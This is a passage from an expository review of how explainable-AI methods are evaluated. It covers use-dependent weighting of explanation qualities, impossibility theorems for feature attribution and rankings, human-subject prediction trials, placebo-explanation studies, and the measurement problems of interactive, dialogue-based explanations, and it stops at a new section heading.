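The team then put the same questions, except those about improving the model, to 32 online workers who owned financial assets. Their scenario was an AI system that helps people invest. Priorities shifted between uses in much the same way for both groups, but the workers cared more than the experts did about explanations tailored to their own needs. The workers rated this quality 4.28 for assessing what a system can do, compared with the experts' 3.63. The experts rated interactivity higher for making decisions, at 4.29 compared with the workers' 3.81.

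Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights. An evaluator would score a method on each quality, multiply each score by its importance for the intended use, and add up the results. Suppose method A scores 0.9 for coverage and 0.5 for comprehensibility, and method B scores 0.5 and 0.9. With the experts' ratings as weights, A wins for auditing and B wins for making decisions:

| Use | Weight of coverage | Weight of comprehensibility | Method A | Method B |
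|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing | 4.37 | 3.49 | 5.68 | 5.33 |
| Making a decision | 3.11 | 3.97 | 4.78 | 5.13 |

The reversal would disappear if B scored 0.8 for comprehensibility instead of 0.9, and A would win for both uses. Most of the ratings lie between 3 and 4.5, so using them as weights changes the winner only when two methods already have close scores. A weighted sum also lets a very clear explanation make up for being unfaithful, which an auditor could hardly accept.

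The survey is good evidence that people expect different things from explanations in different situations. It is weaker evidence about which qualities help, because participants rated imagined scenarios rather than using explanations to do the tasks. Liao and colleagues advise caution about the exact numbers because the samples were small.

### One attribution, two questions

A theorem about feature attribution supports the same case without relying on opinions. It concerns methods with two properties, completeness and linearity.

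A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

Here φ₁ to φₚ are the attributions for the p features. The −80 points in the loan example were such a total. A method is linear if it treats separate parts of a model separately. So when the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), a linear method must give each feature the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

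A model with one feature, t, is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and the model is one of two functions.

| | f(t) = t | f(t) = 3t − 2t² |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline, t = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at the input, t = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at t = 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Output at t = 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.88 |

Completeness requires the attribution to be 1 in both cases. This correctly measures how much the input added over the baseline in both models. It doesn't show whether to raise the input, because raising t increases the first model's output and lowers the second's. Someone who wanted a higher score from the second model should reduce t to 0.75, where the output peaks at 1.125.

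Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this is a general problem. They treat the user's question as a statistical test. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases, and has to answer from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability of answering "rises" when that is true, and sensitivity is the probability of answering "falls" when that is true. Both refer to the worst case among the possible models. For any complete and linear method, and any way of turning attributions into answers:

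specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, and someone who always answers "falls" gets 0 and 1. These strategies reach the limit without using the attribution, so no way of using it can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof works because these attributions depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, which may be far from the input. A mathematician can fix any behaviour near the input, rising or falling, and then change the function elsewhere until the attribution takes any chosen value. A model that rises near the input and one that falls there can therefore have the same attribution, and a user who sees only that number cannot tell them apart. Any summary of a complicated model leaves something out, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that the missing information can always be exactly what the user wanted to know.

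The theorem assumes that the feature can take any value in an interval around the input, and that the baseline includes some values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models are varied enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this last condition, but linear models do not. For a linear model, the user can work out the direction of the effect from the attribution and the feature's distance from the baseline.

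Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages, because a guarantee about the worst case might matter little if bad cases were rare. For one simple family of one-feature models, they prove that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and tested whether attributions could show if increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which use only the model's behavior near the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

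Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the end task first, because a direct method may then be available. An applicant who wants to know whether raising t to 1.1 would help needs only one more run of the model. Checking whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray takes more runs, because the watermark covers several pixels and could change in many ways. For ten pixels and models whose output can't change faster than their input, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to catch over 90% of those whose output moves by more than 1% when the pixels change by 5%, without any false alarms.

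### Rankings when features are correlated

Another proof concerns rankings of features by their overall importance to a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three things people might want from a ranking. It should be faithful, which here means that it puts one feature above another whenever the first has the higher attribution in the model. It should be stable, meaning that it stays the same when someone retrains the model with different random choices. And it should be complete in the sense that it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP.)

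When features are strongly correlated (collinear), no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Two features that carry much the same information can substitute for each other, so training may produce one model that relies more on the first and another, about equally accurate, that relies more on the second. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other. If it is also stable, it uses the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. This is the whole proof, which Caraker and colleagues checked by computer in the proof assistant Lean.

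Their example is a credit model that uses annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which are usually strongly correlated in lending data. Over 20 rounds of retraining, SHAP might rank income as the most important feature in about half the rounds and the debt ratio in the other half. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They address this by averaging the SHAP values of many separately trained models and reporting a tie when two features are interchangeable, which gives a stable ranking but leaves tied features unordered.

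Whoever designs an evaluation protocol therefore has to choose which property to give up, and the right choice depends on the use. An auditor investigating the model a lender runs needs a ranking faithful to that model, even if retraining would change the order. A researcher who wants to learn what predicts default needs a result that doesn't depend on the random choices of one training run, and can accept ties. A benchmark that required all three properties would fail every method whenever features were collinear.

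Caraker and colleagues call it a coin flip when a compliance report names income as the main reason for a refusal. That criticism is fair if the report presents income as the main factor in lending decisions generally. If the report describes the model that made the decision, it can be accurate even though another training run would have produced a different model. Their theorem is also about a feature's overall importance, whereas a refused applicant needs the reasons for one decision.

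### What the theorems do not cover

Attributions can still be useful despite both theorems. In the one-feature example, the attribution of 1 correctly answers a question that some people have about the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues' result also assumes that the user has no other information, so someone who can run the model again, or who knows that it is linear, is in a better position. Their theorem does not cover gradients, because gradients are not complete. Gradients reliably show whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. Caraker and colleagues' result does not apply to independent features, to rankings that allow ties, or to a training procedure that always produces the same model.

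Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study how much the user's other knowledge matters. They start with all the models that the user considers possible and that give the observed prediction, then remove those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models allow fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of other cases than the original set.

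By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree of some size, but it becomes informative if the user also knows that the tree is shallow. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a smooth function. Counterfactuals become informative if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, and gradients if there are known limits on both the slope and how fast the slope changes. The same explanation can therefore be more informative when it comes with a guarantee about the model. Günther and colleagues think their negative results matter less for exploring data or debugging code than for legal or safety-critical uses, where people expect to be able to rely on an explanation.

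All three results are about what someone can validly infer from an explanation. They do not show what people will infer, whether people will make better decisions, or how many evaluation protocols the field needs.

### How many tests does relativity require?

If the best method depends on the use, no single ranking of methods can be right for every use. Evaluators could still agree on one protocol for each class of use, such as auditing a model or advising people on how to get a different outcome. Each lender, hospital and car maker would not necessarily need its own test.

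On the means-end account, one explanation method may suit several ends because, as Buchholz notes, different ends can call for overlapping sets of means. The survey by Liao and colleagues offers modest support for this. They gave experts scenarios in investment, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis and predicting reoffending, and found no significant difference between the five. Priorities depended on what people wanted to do with the explanation, not on the field. But each expert saw only one scenario, and with about seven experts per scenario, the survey could easily have missed real differences.

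The direct test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is itself a shared protocol for one class of use. An evaluator chooses a feature, a range and the size of change that matters, then runs the model repeatedly. The procedure is the same for a loan model and an X-ray classifier.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) proposes a separate measure for each purpose but builds them all on one pattern:

M(p) = average performance at purpose p after people interact with the explanation

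Performance is averaged over many pairings of people and AI systems because people differ in expertise and systems differ in quality. If an engineer uses attributions to debug a classifier, performance might be how well the repaired classifier resists attempts to fool it. For a safety driver in a self-driving car, it might be how accurately the driver predicts whether the car will brake for no reason. Two explanation methods can be compared when they are tested for the same purpose, but not by setting a score from one of these uses against a score from the other.

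It is difficult to decide how broad a class can be. A reasonable rule is that a class is too broad if the better method changes from one case to another within it. "Explanations for loan applicants" fails this rule, because the best explanation for contesting a refusal may not be the best one for planning a new application. "Explanations for people who want a different outcome" might be narrow enough to cover both loans and job applications. Only experiments can settle such cases, and the studies of fraud analysts discussed later, under transfer between settings, are among the few that address the question.

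Narrow classes also have drawbacks. Liao and Xiao (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, recommend that researchers identify typical use cases, find out what people need in each, and then develop cheaper tests that stand in for those needs. They also cite a long-standing observation from social science that a more realistic study can be harder to control, and its results may apply to fewer other situations. A test with one bank's loan officers and software would show a lot about that bank but perhaps little about other banks.

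Separate tests also make it easier for the designer of a new method to choose a test that the method does well on. If it does badly on faithfulness, the designer could present it as a tool for quick decisions, where users may accept a rougher explanation. This is harder if designers state the use before seeing any results, which the means-end account already requires.

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that faithfulness is necessary in most cases, because an explanation meant to reflect a model has to be consistent with it, and that further requirements depend on the use. Faithfulness was rated highly for all six uses, which fits this view. But an evaluator still has to decide which aspect of the model's behaviour the explanation should be faithful to, as the disagreements between faithfulness metrics showed.

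## The case for testing explanations on the people who receive them

An explanation can be faithful in the way its purpose requires and still mean nothing to the person who reads it. Researchers who favour testing explanations on people therefore hold that only the recipient can show whether an explanation has worked. Suh and colleagues compare giving an explanation to sending a signal, which proves little until someone confirms that it arrived and made sense. They found many papers that treated brevity or everyday language as proof of clarity, although people often find even short texts in their own language confusing.

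Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) make this argument testable in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They cite psychologists who hold that explanations help people learn rules they can apply to new cases. Someone who understands a model should therefore be able to predict what it will do with an input they have not seen. A printout of every parameter in a network would be completely faithful, but nobody could use it to make predictions. A simple rule that misdescribed the network would be easy to remember but would lead to wrong predictions. Both would do badly in a test of how well people predict the model.

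Critics object that people are biased and that representative samples are hard to find. Suh and colleagues reply that the same is true of ImageNet and every other common benchmark, but researchers use them anyway. They make an exception for scientists who use explanations to discover something about their own subject, because experts can check the proposed principle directly. Their reply does not address Herman's objection that people favour explanations that fit what they already believe. How far that objection applies depends on the task people do in a trial.

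### What a trial can ask people to do

The table shows how five common instruments would work with the loan officer as the participant. The last column lists ways to score well without understanding the model any better.

| Instrument | The officer's task | How the score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Say how satisfying or trustworthy the explanations are | The reasons match what the officer already believed |
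| Forward simulation | Predict the model's decision on a new application | The model approves nearly everyone, so "approve" is usually right |
| Counterfactual simulation | Predict the decision after a change, such as card use falling from 85% to 45% | Few of the changes alter the decision, so "no change" is usually right |
| Error detection | Pick out decisions that result from a fault in the model | The officer calls every decision faulty |
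| Retention test | Do one of these tasks later, without explanations | The officer already knew the subject |

Rating scales measure how people feel about an explanation, not how well they understand it. Those feelings matter to a company whose customers ignore explanations they dislike.

Forward simulation measures whether people can predict the model's output. Colin and colleagues hide the explanations during the test, because an explanation that only gave away the model's answer would otherwise get a perfect score. In two of their three tasks, they also choose images so that the model is wrong on half of them. If they didn't, a participant who just named the right animal would seem to understand any model that was usually right.

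Counterfactual simulation tests whether people know what a decision depends on. An officer may correctly predict refusals for applicants with low incomes and high card use without knowing which matters more. Asking how the decision would change if only an applicant's card use fell would show whether the officer knows.

Error detection is a suitable test of explanations meant for developers and auditors. Researchers build a model with a known fault and ask people to find it. Colin and colleagues describe one such study with synthetic data. Participants given counterfactual explanations, or explanations based on named concepts, did no better than those given none. Even a good result would show only that people can find the planted fault, and a real one might be harder to recognise.

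People take a retention test without the explanations, so it measures what they have learned rather than what they can read off an explanation. In the trials below that removed the explanations, people took the test within minutes, so the results are weak evidence of what a loan officer would remember a month later.

### Learning to predict an image classifier

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid each of them $1.40 for five to eight minutes' work. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the labels a network had given them, then predicted the network's labels for seven new images. Most groups also saw an explanation with each training image, and everyone could look back at the training images during the test. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so nothing learned from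 one method could carry over to another.

The measure of success is called Utility-K:

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the network's label for a new image x, and P is the probability that a participant predicts it correctly. ψ⁽ᴷ⁾ stands for someone who has studied K images with explanations, and ψ⁽⁰⁾ for someone who has studied the same images and labels without them. A Utility-K of 1 means the explanations made no difference. After 15 images of huskies and wolves, people who had seen GradCAM explanations predicted 84.1% of the labels correctly, and people without explanations predicted 62.9%, so Utility-15 is 84.1 / 62.9 = 1.34. An overall Utility score combines the results of the three rounds.

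Colin and colleagues chose three tasks to represent different uses of explanations. In the first, the network told huskies from wolves by the background, and participants had to notice this bias. The second used leaves from two plant families that cannot be told apart by shape, so participants had to learn subtler features such as their veins and edges. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard ImageNet network often confuses, and participants had to work out when it would go wrong.

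About 240 people passed the screening for each task, or roughly 30 in each of eight groups. One group saw no explanations. A control group saw maps of visually striking areas, computed without using the network, in case any extra picture made people pay more attention. Each of the other six groups saw explanations from an attribution method, such as Occlusion, which covers part of the image and measures how the output changes. Scores in bold were significantly better than those of the group with no explanations.

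| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient-Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |

SmoothGrad was the only method that clearly helped on two tasks. Plain gradients tied for last among the real methods on huskies and wolves, but tied for first on leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

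The sizes of the scores can't be compared across tasks. People without explanations predicted 78.6% of the leaf labels in the last round, so even perfect predictions would have given a Utility-15 of 1.27. For huskies and wolves, the limit was 1.59. With about 30 people in each group, the trial could also have missed a small benefit.

Colin and colleagues suspect that attributions failed on the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. If a map highlights a fox's ears, participants don't know whether the network responds to their width or their shape. In support of this, the team found that explanations helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike on an automatic measure of visual similarity. This is only a correlation across three tasks, but it suggests a fault that a deletion test would not detect. Such a test would count the highlight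 as faithful if the network uses the ears, even if people learn nothing from it.

### Predicting a language model from its own explanations

A language model can explain its answers in sentences, which could convey what matters as well as where to look. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations help people in a counterfactual simulation. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), answered yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. It explained each answer either by reasoning step by step beforehand or by justifying the answer afterwards.

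Twenty-eight student volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a changed version of the question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. Hong and Roth used 50 starting questions and changed each in seven ways. Language models wrote three of the changed versions freely. The other four followed principles of how people converse, with changes such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

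Average confidence rose from 3.21 without explanations to 4.38 with them, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Each phase had 100 predictions for each of the seven kinds of change, so a gain this small could easily be chance. The benefit also depended on the kind of change. Accuracy rose from 76% to 82% when the new question added a fact, but fell from 56% to 54% when GPT-3.5, an older model, wrote the new question. When the new question had an added "if" clause meant to reverse the answer, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

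The participants' written reasons suggest why the explanations helped unevenly. People did well when an explanation stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but had trouble when the question changed a condition the explanation did not mention. Some switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a detail that sounded relevant. In one example, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would call police officers dangerous.

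Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations can help people anticipate what a model will do, but warn that their sample was small. Their human results support this conclusion only weakly. The gain was small, and practice could account for some of it because the phase with explanations always came second. Colin and colleagues criticise an earlier study for using the same order, and they avoided the problem by assigning different people to each condition.

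### Why ratings mislead

If Hong and Roth had measured only confidence, the explanations would have looked like a clear success. This may be because people respond more to the presence of an explanation than to its content.

The classic evidence comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached people at a university copying machine and asked to use it first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard either a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which the researchers called "placebic". The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person.

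| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for large ones. Langer and colleagues had predicted this, on the theory that people start to think about a reason once agreeing takes some effort.

The study falls well short of proving that any reason will do, though writers often cite it as proof. For small favours, 9 of 15 people agreed without a reason and 14 of 15 agreed with an empty one. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the Interpretation of a Study on Mindlessness*, considers the data too noisy to support firm conclusions and points out that the popular version leaves out the result for large favours. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*, failed to reproduce the findings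 in two further studies at copying machines, although she used different reasons. Langer and colleagues answered that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues later looked for the same effect in AI systems in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They divided 30 people into three groups, which used a prototype food recommendation app with no explanations, placebo explanations or real ones. Placebo and real explanations produced similar levels of trust, but with so few people, the study could have missed a considerable difference.

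A common way to evaluate a new explanation method is to survey users on whether they are more satisfied with its explanations than with none. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) of the University of Tulsa argued that almost any coherent explanation will pass that test. If so, passing it is no evidence of quality. They tested the idea on people learning chess tactics from an AI assistant. A placebo explanation might say that a move was "the most advantageous", which participants already knew because the assistant had recommended it. An informative one might point out that the move attacked the king and a rook at once.

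Their results did not support the claim that any explanation beats none. The 96 people who answered the survey gave similar ratings whether they had received informative explanations, placebos or nothing. The team suspects that the explanations annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. But in the test that followed, which included no explanations, people who had earlier received informative ones scored higher than those who had received placebos, though not significantly higher than those who had received none.

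*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger trial by the same team, with 189 people. Participants had to choose the best age for hypothetical people to claim Social Security, the US public pension. They practised on ten cases, with or without explanations, and then did ten more on their own. An informative explanation might say that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. The placebo explanation for the same case said only that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits.

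In the test, people missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years after informative explanations, 3.05 after placebos and 2.87 after no explanation. Informative explanations clearly reduced error compared with placebos. Compared with no explanation, they led to significantly higher bonus payments for accuracy, but the difference in average error was not quite significant. Satisfaction with the assistant was statistically equivalent for informative and placebo explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Placebos again did no better than no explanation in ratings of the practice session.

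These two trials therefore support a narrower claim than the team set out to prove. Satisfaction ratings can fail to distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one, but an empty explanation does not always get better ratings than no explanation. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect with language models in place of human participants, where added text raised confidence regardless of its content.

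In the Social Security trial, some survey ratings were more closely related to test performance than others. People who said the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39), as did those who said the explanations had helped them (−0.32). Satisfaction with the assistant, measured with statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent", had almost no relation to error (−0.07). But participants filled in the survey after seeing their test results, so the first two ratings may partly reflect those results.

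Poor explanations can also make people trust an AI less. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked participants to guess whether songs had done well in the Eurovision Song Contest. Those who received plausible but unfaithful explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those who received none. People do pay some attention to an explanation's content, but in the first study they used it to judge the classifier's accuracy and judged wrongly.

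People can also overestimate how well they have understood an explanation, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* with 40 participants in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers. The participants, who had no technical training, tried to work out how a model behaved in general from SHAP explanations of individual decisions. They felt they understood less after the researchers tested them. A survey may therefore produce higher ratings before such a test than after it, so a protocol that uses ratings has to specify when to collect them.

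### How rarely researchers test people

Suh and colleagues' figure of 0.7%, or 128 papers with human tests out of 18,254, depends heavily on how they searched. They searched Scopus, a database of research literature, for papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. They then kept only those in which a word such as "human" or "user" came just before one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "feedback", which left 253. The team read these, removed 16 that were off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested an explanation method with people.

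The search could find a human test only if the paper's title or abstract described it in those words. The list omitted "study", so it would miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". It would also miss the Social Security trial, whose abstract mentions participants and user surveys but none of the required phrases. The 18,254 papers also include many kinds of research, some of which may not need a human test. The 0.7% is therefore best read as a minimum. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are imprecise, but note that even ten times as many tests would bring the share to only 7%.

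Suh and colleagues also cite a survey by Meike Nauta and colleagues, which found that 1 in 5 of about 300 papers from leading AI conferences evaluated their methods with users. This figure is a better guide to how often researchers test their own methods on people, at least at those conferences. Smaller surveys found such tests in none of 23 papers at a 2017 workshop on explainable AI and in 8 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

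Of the 237 papers whose abstracts seemed to describe a human test, 128 (54%) had one. Suh and colleagues report 54% in their results but 56% in their discussion. In some of the other 109 papers, researchers compared explanations with labels that people had provided earlier. In others, they argued that their models were explainable by design and needed no test.

Cost alone cannot explain why human tests are so rare. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one more method on one of their tasks would cost about $50. But that estimate is for a short session with crowd workers, and a loan officer's time would cost much more.

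### Who takes part

In many of the 128 papers, researchers recruited students, even when the explanations were meant for doctors, pilots or security specialists. In others, they relied on two or three experts. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and many did not describe the participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers. Suh and colleagues worry that participants with ties to a team may have reasons to praise its method. Some tests were also too easy to pass, such as asking people whether an explanation was "explainable", yes or no, or having them compare it with one that contained grammatical errors.

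Crowd workers are a good choice for some tests. Most refused loan applicants have no technical training, so members of the public can test whether a refusal letter is clear. Colin and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations could teach people who knew no botany, so crowd workers suited the leaf task. They would be much less suitable for testing explanations meant for botanists, who already know which features of a leaf to examine. The students in Hong and Roth's trial were unusual, since 18 of the 28 described themselves as very familiar with language models. People with less experience might have found GPT-4 harder to predict or gained more from its explanations.

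Two or three experts can point out a missing fact or a confusing term, but they cannot show that an explanation generally helps. If an explanation has no effect, and each of three experts is equally likely to do slightly better or worse with it by chance, all three will still do better one time in eight.

Experts' opinions of an explanation also need checking. Shymanski and colleagues cite evidence that ratings are more informative when they come from people who know the subject, but Suh and colleagues cite work in which experts greatly overestimated how well they understood explanation methods they had helped design. So a trial with loan officers would still need to test what they can predict or decide, preferably with officers who did not help design the explanations.

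## The case for evaluating explanation as a dialogue

The people who studied maps of huskies and wolves could not ask what a highlighted patch meant. When people explain things to each other, they can usually ask questions. A refused applicant might ask the loan officer why card use counts so heavily, fail to understand the answer, say so, and get a better one. Some researchers therefore see explaining as a process in which two parties reach common ground, where each understands enough of what the other knows and means. If they are right, rating one fixed output measures the wrong thing, because the output is only one step in that process.

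Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that evaluators should assess the whole exchange. They imagine a student who gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong three times. An AI tutor gives her the same correct explanation each time, but her real difficulty is misreading which term to isolate first. A rater who saw the explanation once would probably find it accurate and clear, because the failure appears only across the repeated attempts.

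In one of Mathur and Desai's scenarios, a travel assistant tells a man that it recommended family-friendly parks because he had mentioned travelling with a child. The reason sounds right, but he cannot tell whether his remark affected the recommendation or the assistant constructed the reason afterwards. The danger is that a conversation can make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful. Mathur and Desai adapted the scenarios from earlier research and ran no experiment of their own.

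Sokol and Flach give a practical reason for dialogue. A designer can rarely find out in advance what the explainee already knows, but in a conversation people's questions and mistakes reveal it.

This is a good argument for testing dialogues, but tests of fixed explanations are still useful. An applicant who receives only a letter needs to understand it without asking questions. And if the SHAP values behind a chatbot are wrong, a chatbot that explains them well will mislead users more effectively.

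### Four requirements for an interactive explanation

Sokol and Flach take four requirements from research on explanatory debugging, in which people use explanations to find and correct a model's faults. The examples in the table are invented.

| Requirement | What the explainer must do | Example with the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Let the explainee learn, respond and get an updated explanation until they are satisfied | The applicant asks about card use, then about income |
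| Responsive to feedback | Act on feedback, or give a precise reason for not acting on it | The applicant cannot earn more, so the explainer looks for changes that leave income alone |
| Reversible | Let the explainee withdraw feedback or undo an experiment | The applicant tries a card use of 45%, then goes back to the real figure |
| Incremental | Connect each piece of feedback to a visible change in the explanation | The explainer shows which suggestions disappeared when the applicant ruled out a higher income |

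An evaluator can check some of this by computation, such as whether an undo restores the applicant's original explanation. But an explainer could meet all four requirements and still leave the applicant confused, so these checks cannot replace a test of understanding.

Responsiveness can also conflict with faithfulness. Suppose the applicant insists that income had nothing to do with the refusal, although it lowered the score by 20 points. An explainer that drops income from its explanation has responded to the feedback but misled the applicant. It should keep income in and explain why. A good test of responsiveness therefore includes some feedback that the explainer should reject.

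### Turns within a session

Interaction can happen in three loops: turns within one session, feedback that changes the explainer or the model, and rounds in which designers test a system on users and revise it. Each makes measurement harder in a different way.

In a dialogue, people who ask different questions receive different explanations, so an average test score describes the whole system, and a poor score does not show which explanation failed. People may also improve during a session for reasons other than the explanations. Someone who predicts the model's output better on the tenth case than on the first may have learned from the explanations or just from seeing more cases.

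Test questions can teach too. Sokol and Flach suggest that a machine could check an explainee's understanding by asking them questions in a "questioning dialogue". But if it asks a loan officer whether an applicant would get the loan at a card use of 45%, the officer can guess from the question that card use matters. Liu, Li and Briskin (2026), who propose interactive explanations of data in *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations*, add that such checks may disrupt the conversation. The explainer could instead infer understanding from what people ask and do, but Liu, Li and Briskin warn that this may not give it enough information to be reliable.

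Explainees also choose when to stop, which can make a dialogue look better than it is. In a hypothetical trial, 100 people receive a fixed explanation, 100 others have a dialogue, and everyone then takes the same test.

| Group | People | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed explanation | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Dialogue, stopped when satisfied | 70 | 49 | 70% |
| Dialogue, never satisfied | 30 | 12 | 40% |
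| Dialogue, everyone | 100 | 61 | 61% |

A fair comparison includes everyone the researchers assigned to each group. On that basis, the dialogue raises the pass rate by one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The gain seems to be 10 points if the evaluator counts only the satisfied people, but their 70% pass rate is not comparable with the 60%, because they may have been the ones who would have passed anyway.

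Satisfaction is somewhat informative in this example, since satisfied people passed more often than the others. But 21 of the 70 stopped because they thought they understood, and then failed.

Researchers can limit early stopping by requiring a minimum number of questions. The trial in *Explanation Navigator* required participants to ask the chatbot at least five questions about each of two applicants. This gives everyone some of the treatment, but it also makes people ask questions they would not have asked on their own, so the result may not hold for users who are free to stop.

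### Feedback that alters the explainer or the model

Some systems use feedback to change how they explain. If a loan officer asks for shorter explanations, the explainer may give shorter ones from then on. The lender's model doesn't change, so neither do the correct answers to a test about it. But the explanations at the end of the trial differ from those at the start.

Feedback that changes the model causes a bigger problem, because the right answers change too. Suppose loan officers object that the three-feature model gives too much weight to credit history, and the developer cuts that weight from 5 points a year to 1. An applicant earns $45,000, uses 30% of the card limit and has five years of credit history. The original model gives 530 + 90 − 30 + 25 = 615 points and approves the loan. The revised model gives 595 and refuses it. An officer who understood the original model perfectly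 would now predict the wrong decision.

A revised model can also be easier to predict. If the developer removed card use from the model, officers would have less to learn, and their scores might rise even if the explanations were no better. The evaluator therefore has to save every version of the model and state which version each test question is about.

An evaluator can isolate the effect of the feedback by letting it change the model for a random half of the participants and only recording it for the rest. But the system is then unresponsive for the second half unless a message explains why nothing has changed, and that message may affect how they behave. If the participants share one model, the evaluator also has to randomize whole teams, each with its own copy, because one officer's feedback would otherwise change the model for everyone.

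Restoring the old model does not solve the problem either, because the officers will still remember what they learned from the new one.

### Rounds of building, testing and revising

Designers usually try a system on a few people, fix what went wrong and try again. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, did this with an interface that let people change the details of a case and see how the AI's prediction changed. In pilot sessions, some people used the controls only when prompted, while others played with them at length. One participant knew how the controls worked but not what to do with them. The team added a video of an example and a count of the cases each person had explored. It also cut the number of training cases after people complained that training took too long.

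Such revisions improve a system, but they can also fit it too closely to the people who test it. If the same ten loan officers try every version, they get better at the task with practice, and the designers learn what suits those ten. The final version may then score well with them and badly with anyone else. Liu and colleagues avoided some of this problem in their main experiments by letting each person take part only once.

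Picking the best version inflates its measured pass rate, even when each version is tested on new participants. Suppose five versions all have a true pass rate of 60%, and the designers test each on 30 different people. By chance alone, the highest-scoring one will score about 70% on average. The designers should then test the winner on another group of new people and report only that result as its pass rate.

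A design can also become fitted to the questions used to test it. *Explanation Navigator* interviewed nine people about charts that explain credit scores, using four types of question, and added the recurring misreadings to its chatbot's knowledge base. It then tested the chatbot on 316 people with the same four types of question and one new type. The test used new participants and new credit applicants, so it is good evidence that the chatbot corrects the misreadings it was designed for, but weaker evidence about mistakes that did not come up in the interviews.

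### Experiments with conversational explanations

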